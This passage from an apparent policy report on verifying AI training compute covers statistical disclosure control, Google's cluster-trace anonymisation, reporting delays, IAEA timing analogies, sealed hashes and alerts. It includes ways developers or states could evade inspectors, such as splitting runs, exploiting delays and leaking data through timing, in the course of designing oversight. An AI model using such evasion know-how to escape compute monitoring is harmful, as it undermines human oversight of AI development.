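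The agencies may yet adopt something similar. In February 2026 they asked for comments on new guidance for collaboration between competitors, as National Law Review's *FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comments on Business Collaboration Guidance* (2026) reports. In its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission Regarding Guidance* (2026), ITIF asked them to restore the old safety zone as a starting point, arguing that companies benefit from a clear rule. The agencies were still revising their guidance in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

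The Justice Department has argued that aggregation alone doesn't make an exchange of data lawful. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) describes the department's statement in a case about turkey producers that allegedly shared confidential data through a benchmarking service. The department argued that the plaintiffs did not have to prove that the producers had exchanged individual or non-aggregated data. AI developers that voluntarily pooled their usage figures would therefore need legal advice even if they shared only totals.

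The table applies each test to the two worked cases.

| Test | 50, 30, 15 and 5 | 50, 45 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At least three contributors | Pass | Pass |
| Largest share no more than 90% | Pass | Pass |
| p% rule, p = 10 | Pass | Fail |
| (p,q) rule, p = 10 and q = 20 | Fail | Fail |
| Antitrust limits on number and share | Fail | Fail |

### Subtracting one total from the next

Monthly totals can each pass the p% rule and still reveal a new training run. Suppose an office publishes the firms' total chip use for each 30-day period. Ten days before the end of period 2, firm C starts a run on 16,384 newly rented chips, the number Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The other firms' use doesn't change.

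| Period | C's use, million chip-hours | Total for all four firms | Increase since period 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 100.0 | – |
| 2 | 18.9 | 103.9 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 111.8 | 11.8 |

All three totals pass at p = 10, but the increase has only one contributor. In period 3, the increase is 11.8 million chip-hours, or 16,384 chips running for 720 hours. The increase in period 2 was a third of this, so the run must have started ten days before that period ended. When the run finishes, a rival can add up the increases to get the run's chip-hours and estimate its training compute from them.

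The totals don't show which firm started the run. A, B and D each know only that they didn't start it, so they would need other information, such as news of a large chip order, to identify C.

Real usage would also be less steady. If the other firms' combined use varied by 2 million chip-hours, the estimated starting date could be wrong by about five days. If C ran the job on chips it already rented, the total of all allocated chip-hours wouldn't change, and the run would show up only in a total that covered training alone.

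The office can't apply the p% rule unchanged to the monthly changes, because the rule works only when no contribution is negative, and a firm's contribution is negative when its use falls. For figures that can be negative, sdcTools suggests a lower value of p, on the assumption that outsiders know less about each contribution. That adjustment would be wrong for a firm if its rivals know its usage is steady.

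Outsiders can also calculate a withheld figure by subtracting published figures from the same period. In one of sdcTools' examples, an office publishes the production of a whole sector, 56,600, and of two of its three subsectors, 47,600 and 8,002. It withholds the third, but anyone can calculate that it is 998. To protect it, the office has to withhold a second subsector or the sector total.

Even then, the remaining figures may limit a hidden number to a narrow range. In another example, four hidden non-negative numbers form a square whose rows add up to 7 and 3 and whose columns add up to 6 and 4. The number in the first row and first column must be between 3 and 6. A table of chip-hours by region and chip type would have the same weakness, and the ranges would be narrower if one hidden entry were known to be small.

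### Rounding into wide bands

Rounding can hide small changes. If the office reported only which band of 25 million chip-hours the total fell into, all three totals above would appear as "100 to 125", and readers could not detect the new run.

This protection fails when a change crosses the edge of a band. If the total had started at 115, C's run would have pushed it to 126.8 in period 3, and the published band would have become "125 to 150". A rival would then know that usage had risen, though not by how much. If the rival had already heard that C was renting more chips, the change of band would support the rumour.

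Bands for individual firms are riskier. C's own use rises from 15 to 26.8, so it would move from "0 to 25" to "25 to 50" in period 3. This would identify C as the firm that had expanded and show that it now used at least 25. A reporting threshold, such as the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP, works like two adjacent bands. A firm that reports crossing it reveals that a large run exists, but little about its exact compute.

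When a total often crosses the edge between two bands, an observer can recover much of the detail that rounding removed. Reiss, Wilkes and Hellerstein (2012) describe this problem for rounded times in *Obfuscatory obscanturism*, a paper on how Google prepared cluster records for public release. The same reasoning applies to totals. For example, if a weekly total follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 units, and it is above a band edge of 125 in 84% of weeks, its average is about one standard deviation above the edge, or 129. An observer who followed the totals for long enough would know the average quite accurately, even though the office had published only wide bands.

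### Differential privacy

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee that rounding lacks. A procedure for producing a statistic is differentially private if adding or removing any one record changes the probability of each result by no more than a set factor:

probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it

The same limit applies with the two probabilities swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. When ε is 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with the record as without it.

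The usual way to protect a total is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a sharp peak. The average size of the noise is the largest contribution the office wants to hide, divided by ε.

In the three-firm case, suppose the office wants to hide whether A took part. The total is 97 with A and 47 without it, so the noise has to mask a difference of 50. At ε = 1, the average error would be 50, more than half the total, and the error would exceed 50 more than a third of the time. The office could easily publish 40 or 150 when the true figure was 97, which would make the statistic almost useless.

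Weaker protection doesn't solve the problem. At ε = 5 the average error falls to 10, but some results are 148 times as likely if A took part as if it didn't. A published figure close to 97 would then leave little doubt about whether A took part.

The difficulty comes from the small number of firms. If 10,000 firms used 100,000 units in total and none used more than 50, the same noise would cause an average error of only 0.05%. Differential privacy therefore suits large surveys much better than surveys of a handful of AI developers.

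Publishing repeatedly requires even more noise. Each release uses up part of a privacy budget, so an office that wanted to keep the total ε at 1 over a year of monthly totals would have to use an ε of 1/12 for each release. The average error in each monthly total would rise to 600 units.

An office could add much less noise if it protected individual jobs instead of firms. If no job used more than 1 unit, the average error at ε = 1 would be 1 unit. But a developer's total use would then be clearly visible, and the developer may want to hide that total. Reiss and colleagues similarly note that differential privacy leaves many competitive concerns unaddressed because it preserves aggregate values by design. They add that it may be hard to decide how many records to hide. This is also hard for a frontier run, because failures often split it into a long chain of jobs.

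### How Google altered its cluster records

Google faced most of these difficulties when it gave researchers detailed records of a working cluster. In November 2011 it released 29 days of job requests and usage data from about 11,000 computers. It could not release only totals, because researchers needed records of individual jobs to test scheduling methods.

According to Reiss and colleagues, Google dealt with its most difficult competitive concerns through its choice of which cluster to release. Records from a single cluster would not reveal the size of its whole fleet. Google picked an older cluster without unusual hardware, so readers could learn little about its latest purchases. The cluster also ran a mixture of services rather than mainly a particularly sensitive one, such as the system that serves advertisements.

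Google then replaced the names of users and jobs with codes that outsiders could not reverse without a secret key, but kept the codes consistent so that researchers could follow a job across repeated runs. It replaced software versions with numbers that preserved only their order, so versions 2.4, 2.6 and 3.0 became 1, 2 and 3. It also rescaled processor and memory figures so that the largest machine had a capacity of 1.0, and reduced their precision.

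The team knew that rescaling would probably not hide processor use. Many programs use exactly one processor core, so a graph of usage has a spike at that value, and anyone who finds it can work out the true scale. The spike was still visible when Reiss and colleagues grouped the figures into steps of a fifth of a core. Random noise would not have helped much, because tasks within a job tend to behave alike and an outsider could average across them to reduce the noise.

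Scaling would be at least as easy to undo in training records, since one known job is enough. Suppose a host divided every chip count by the same secret number. If a developer had publicly said that one of the recorded runs used 16,384 chips, an outsider who recognised that run could calculate the secret number and recover the chip count of every other job.

Dates can identify a job even when its name is hidden. Reiss and colleagues explain that an outsider could recognise Gmail in a set of records by matching a burst of failed tasks to the date of a publicised outage. Similarly, a burst of serving activity on the day a developer launches an AI model might identify that developer's jobs. A host could shift all the dates by the same secret amount, but one recognised event would reveal the shift.

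Google's most effective protection, choosing which cluster to show, wouldn't suit an inspection, because a developer could choose one without any prohibited training. A frontier run may also occupy a whole cluster, so even a well-chosen sample wouldn't mix it with much other work. Reiss and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove that a set of records is free of secrets.

### Totals within one firm

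A total over all of one firm's jobs protects different information from a total over several firms. It has only one contributor, so it reveals exactly how many chip-hours the firm used, but it hides how the firm divided them among its jobs.

For example, if A reports only that it used 50 million chip-hours in a month, nobody can tell how many runs it did or how often they stopped. Even the hundreds of stops in Meta's Llama 3.1 run wouldn't show up in a monthly total if Meta kept the chips allocated throughout. The total also doesn't show which chips exchanged data, so a reader can't infer the parallelism layout or estimate the number of parameters from traffic volumes.

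The total still sets an upper bound on the firm's largest run. If A's chips were H100s running at peak BF16 throughput, 50 million chip-hours would give 1.8×10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, they would give 7.1×10²⁵. An inspector enforcing a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP could conclude that A probably hadn't exceeded it that month, but couldn't be certain without evidence of utilisation.

A run may also last longer than one reporting period. Over three months at the same rate, A could perform 2.1×10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation, and it could have used it all on one run. The inspector would then need to know how A had divided its chips, which the total doesn't show.

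If a firm does little except train one large model, its total may be close to the size of that run. On the Kalos cluster at Shanghai AI Laboratory, pretraining took 94% of GPU time. If all of this had gone to a single run, the cluster's total would have overstated the run's size by only 6%. The total would reveal less about training at a large company that also serves many users, but it would also give an inspector a less useful upper limit on that training.

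### Why inspectors need figures for each firm

A total across firms can't show whether a particular firm has exceeded its limit unless the total is itself within that limit, in which case no firm can have exceeded it. Suppose each firm may use up to 40 million chip-hours a month, and four firms use 100 million in total. One firm broke the rule if they used 50, 30, 15 and 5 million, but none did if each used 25 million.

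Hidden use is also hard to detect from such a total. If A left 10 million chip-hours out of its report, the total would fall from 100 million to 90 million. An inspector who saw only the totals couldn't tell whether A had concealed a run or B had rented fewer chips. To find out, the inspector would have to look at the firms separately and compare each one's report with its hosts' records.

The p% rule makes this conflict worse because it requires a statistical office to withhold a total when one firm accounts for most of the use and only one other contributor is sizeable. An inspector would have particular reason to examine such a dominant firm. In a treaty between two states, a combined total wouldn't protect either side, since each could subtract its own use to find the other's.

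An inspector could instead collect each firm's figures and, as statistical offices do, apply these tests only to what it publishes. This would limit what the public and rival developers learn, but the inspector's staff would still know how much each firm had used.

Careful publication would also help the inspector get accurate reports. sdcTools warns that a company that expects a published total to expose it may refuse to answer the next survey, or give false figures if answering is compulsory. False figures would do more damage in an AI inspection than in most business surveys, because the inspector uses them to decide whether the firm has broken the rules.

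## The effect of delayed reporting on secrecy and detection

An inspector who needs each firm's own figures could receive them after a delay, when they are less useful to rivals. Whether this works depends on how fast the figures go out of date and how much forbidden training a developer could finish before the inspector sees them.

### How long each fact stays valuable

A release date is useful to a rival only until the model comes out. A fixed delay may be too short to protect it, because the delay runs from the date of the record and can end before the release. If an authority published the end date of pretraining 90 days late, at most two of the five models with known gaps between training and release would already have come out. An authority could instead hold the record until launch, with a deadline for publishing it if the model never comes out.

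A compute total loses value more slowly. Rivals use it to judge how much they must spend to keep up, and that amount rises as training runs grow. If the largest runs double in compute every six months, a 30-day-old figure is about 11% below the current level, and a 90-day-old one is about 29% below. A rival that knows the growth rate can correct for this.

A model's training compute doesn't change, and outsiders may still want to know it long after release. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, but in data that runs to June 2026, Epoch AI still labels its estimate of that model's compute, 6.6×10²⁵ FLOP, as speculative. Even a record published 90 days after release would have given rivals a figure they could not otherwise confirm.

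Information about a model's architecture may stay relevant for longer, because a developer can build several products on one pretraining run. Epoch AI lists the same compute, 4.4×10²⁴ FLOP, for GLM-4.5, GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released between August and December 2025. All three may share a pretraining run, though Epoch AI may have reused its estimate. Z.ai publishes its models' weights, so their parameter counts are public. But if a secretive developer reused a pretraining run over the same period, a parameter count inferred from that run would still describe its newest model more than four months after the first release.

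A design also loses value when other developers publish something as good. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, whose designs anyone can inspect, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. That lag is only a rough guide to how long a design secret lasts, because a model can match another's scores with a different design.

### The seven-week yardstick

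Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. *The Epoch Brief* (8 July 2026) reports that 17 models held first place between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks.

If a record lost its value once another model took the lead, a delay of 90 days from release would usually be long enough, but 30 days often would not. The former antitrust rule that data should be more than three months old would also usually require a long enough delay.

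But this measure is rough, partly because a lead can end when a company overtakes its own model, which doesn't show that a rival has caught up. Epoch AI's dates show that of the five longest completed leads after GPT-4's, three ended this way, all at OpenAI: o1 overtook o1-mini, GPT-5 overtook o3-pro, and GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5.

Epoch AI also counts any increase in score as a change of leader, even if it is within the margin of error. Counting only statistically significant changes would lengthen several leads. Past scores can shift when Epoch AI updates the index, and the latest lead had not ended when Epoch AI did the calculation. Leads also vary widely in length, with GPT-4's lasting 352 days and o1's 98. Most importantly, the index measures benchmark performance, which is only indirectly related to the value of a usage record.

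A training record may stay useful to a rival state for much longer. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. A record disclosed 90 days after an American model's release would therefore have reached Chinese readers before their own developers had matched the model.

### What a delay costs in detection

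If the delay applies to the inspector as well as the public, it gives a developer time to train unobserved:

undetected compute = daily compute × delay

At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 3.4×10²⁴ FLOP a day. The table shows how much computation they could perform before an inspector received the first day's record.

| Delay | Undetected compute | Equivalent in known training runs |
|---|---|---|
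| 1 day | 3.4×10²⁴ FLOP | One DeepSeek-V3 |
| 30 days | 1.0×10²⁶ FLOP | 2.7 times Llama 3.1 405B |
| 90 days | 3.1×10²⁶ FLOP | 8 times Llama 3.1 405B |

The cluster would reach a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP in just over 29 days. With a 30-day reporting delay, inspectors would get their first evidence after the run had passed the limit, whereas a one-day delay would leave them four weeks to intervene. The same cluster could perform 4.8×10²⁵ FLOP during the EU's two-week notification period.

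Reporting in batches makes the effective delay longer. If a state reports each month's use 30 days after the month ends, chip use on the first day of the month stays hidden for 60 days. By then the cluster could have performed about 2×10²⁶ FLOP, and the inspectors would still need time to analyse the report.

The formula also gives the longest delay an agreement could allow, which is the compute limit divided by daily compute. For a limit of 10²⁶, this is about 179 days for 16,384 H100s and about nine days for 100,000 GB300s, at the relative speeds NVIDIA measured. The parties to an agreement could therefore decide how much undetected compute to accept and use that to calculate a delay for each owner. They would have to count all of an owner's sites together, because six clusters of 16,384 chips can do almost as much work as one cluster of 100,000 chips of the same type.

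The number of chips matters as much as how long they run. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as the use of thousands of AI chips for multiple months. A 30-day reporting delay seems reasonable for a three-month run, since inspectors would still have two months to respond. But 100,000 chips can do in four and a half days the work that 5,000 chips do in 90 days, so the larger cluster would finish before inspectors received the report.

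Better training methods also let a developer train more models of a given capability during the same reporting delay. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scored 149.7, almost the same as GPT-5's 150.0. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 9.7×10²⁴ FLOP, about a seventh of its estimate for GPT-5. If both estimates are right, the number of such models that the same hardware could train during a 30-day delay rose from one and a half to ten in less than nine months. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, so the ratio could be far off, but an agreement would still need to review its delays as methods improve.

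### How nuclear inspectors set their timing

The IAEA uses a similar calculation to decide how quickly its inspectors must be able to detect a diversion of nuclear material. Its inspection criteria base this deadline on conversion time, which its safeguards glossary defines as the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb.

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
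|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in oxides and other unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months |

The estimates are cautious because they assume that the state has already built the necessary plants, tested its processes and prepared the rest of the bomb, and they leave out the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon. An AI inspector could be similarly cautious by assuming that a developer has its data and code ready and only needs to run the chips. At peak BF16 speed instead of 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days.

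The agency also sets quantities, such as 8 kg of plutonium, and looks for signs that a state has diverted that much, either all at once or in small amounts over an accounting period. A developer could likewise divide a forbidden run into short pieces. Each piece might look harmless in daily records, so inspectors would also need a running total.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's targets can specify both a time limit for detecting a diversion of nuclear material and the probability of detecting it within that time. An AI agreement would need both, because inspectors who open only a sample of daily records might miss a violation even if the records arrive promptly. Its time limits would also become obsolete faster than those for plutonium, because new chips can shorten training runs but don't make plutonium easier to convert.

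### Deferred publication of large trades

Financial regulators often delay publishing trade details without delaying their own access to them. A dealer that buys a large block of bonds usually has to resell them, and other traders could move prices against it if they saw the purchase immediately. The trade association AFME describes this as "undue risk" for market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell. AFME represents firms that benefit from delayed publication, so it has an interest in defending it, but the mechanism is plausible.

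The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1246* (2025) sets different delays for different markets. Trades in EU emission allowances, which trade easily, must be published by 7 p.m. on the second working day after the trade. For structured finance products, which investors trade much less often, dealers can withhold the volume for up to two weeks. Authorities can allow delays of up to six months for government debt. Trading venues combine trades with these extended delays into weekly totals, which they publish the following Tuesday.

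Parts of the same record can also be published after different delays. ICMA (2025), another trade association, describes a proposal to publish the price of a structured product after two days and the volume after two weeks. Its members objected to the two-day delay for prices because the market is highly illiquid and only institutions trade in it.

These delays apply only to public disclosure. A separate EU rule requires investment firms to report their trades to national authorities by the end of the next working day.

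An AI regulator could do the same by collecting chip-hours daily and publishing them after 90 days. In the example, only one day's compute would then go undetected, because the regulator would not have to wait 90 days for the data. It could publish a finding of compliance immediately and each firm's compute total later, and never publish network records that reveal architecture.

But a dealer's risk mostly ends once it has sold the bonds, whereas a developer may use the same architecture for years. Early access for the regulator protects a developer only if the regulator isn't a rival. If two competing states inspect each other, each wants to keep its records from the other's inspectors.

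### Sealed records

A state can commit itself to a record without showing it to anyone. It calculates a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record, and gives the hash to the inspectors, who can't feasibly work backwards from it to the record. When the state reveals the record later, the inspectors recalculate the hash and check that it matches.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a way to do this with data-center traffic. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. Network taps would copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers and send only hashes of it to the other state. The operator would keep the traffic itself on site.

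Inspectors would later choose hashes at random, and the operator would fail the inspection if it could not supply the matching data. The data would go to a small group of isolated computers at the same site, some belonging to each side. These computers would repeat the original calculation, check whether it broke the rules, and release a result only if they agreed. If they found no problems, the result could be just a list of the hashes they had checked.

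The same method could protect simpler usage records. For example, a state could send a hash of its scheduling records every hour and, after 90 days, reveal the records for randomly chosen days. It would have to add a long random number to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, if a record contained only a chip count, an inspector could hash every plausible count until one matched.

A hash proves that nobody has changed a record since the state sealed it, but the record may have been false from the start. Cankaya's taps address this by recording traffic independently of the operator's logs. They would be harder to use for training than for serving models, because the monitored area might have to include the whole training cluster. Inspectors could instead tap the links between chips, but these carry so much data that they would probably have to sample it. Engineers don't yet know whether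 this would work at realistic speeds and cost.

Sealing doesn't reduce how much training a state could finish before inspectors open the records. With a 90-day delay, the example cluster could still perform 3.1×10²⁶ FLOP. But the state would know that evidence of a violation existed and that inspectors could re-examine it later with better software. Cankaya relies on this to deter cheating, which isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. A state that expected a decisive advantage from a single model might still take that risk.

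### Immediate alerts

An alert could limit the head start while keeping ordinary records sealed. In Cankaya's design, sensors that listen for suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers send inspectors nothing unless they detect a violation. A compute meter could likewise stay silent until the cluster reaches 5×10²⁵ FLOP, then send an alert, at which point the state would have to open its sealed records early. If the meter worked, this would reduce the example cluster's undetected compute from 3.1×10²⁶ to 5×10²⁵ FLOP, regardless of the delay for ordinary records.

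The meter would have to distinguish training from other work. If it counted all work, a site with 100,000 H100s that only served users would also trigger an alert in about 15 days.

The time of an alert also reveals the site's average computing rate. Suppose the meter starts from zero on a known date and sends an alert at 5×10²⁵ FLOP. If the alert arrives 14.6 days later, an inspector can calculate that the site averaged 3.4×10²⁴ FLOP a day, equivalent to 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. If no alert has arrived by day 20, the average must be less than the output of about 73,000 H100s at the same utilisation.

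Sending alerts only at the end of each week would make this inference less precise. The same site would then trigger an alert on day 21, and the inspector would know only that it had crossed the threshold during the third week, which corresponds to between 70,000 and 104,000 chips. The extra wait would allow another 2.2×10²⁵ FLOP of undetected training, so hiding the time of an alert delays detection, as delaying a record does.

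Cankaya recommends sending signals in batches or at random times, partly because a compromised device could hide information in their timing. A device could also reveal one bit by deliberately producing an error that blocks a result. Cankaya therefore suggests that the two sides agree on how many faults to tolerate before they investigate.

Sealed records can also leak information through their timing. If each hash covers a fixed amount of traffic, inspectors can count the hashes per hour to see how busy the site is. The state could hide this by sending one hash every minute, even when there is no traffic.

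An alert may also be false. Cankaya points out that a technical mismatch doesn't show whether someone cheated or a component failed. The states would need an agreed procedure for investigating alerts, because ignoring them would weaken deterrence and treating each one as cheating could destroy the agreement.

### Hosts with live data

Delayed reporting does not protect a developer from a host that already has the records. If a law made SpaceX wait 90 days before reporting Anthropic's use of Colossus, SpaceX would still know about it immediately. The delay could even increase SpaceX's advantage over other developers, who would have to wait for the report.

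Cankaya's system wouldn't solve this problem either. It protects one state from another, and its worst case is a government working together with all its domestic companies. The party that operates the hardware keeps the readable data, so a developer that rents chips from a competitor would still be exposed to that competitor.

A host could delay access to the metadata for its own model developers and executives. Delaying billing totals would cause little disruption, since nobody needs them before the end of the month. But engineers need live readings to find slow or failing chips, so some of the host's employees would still see the most detailed records without delay.
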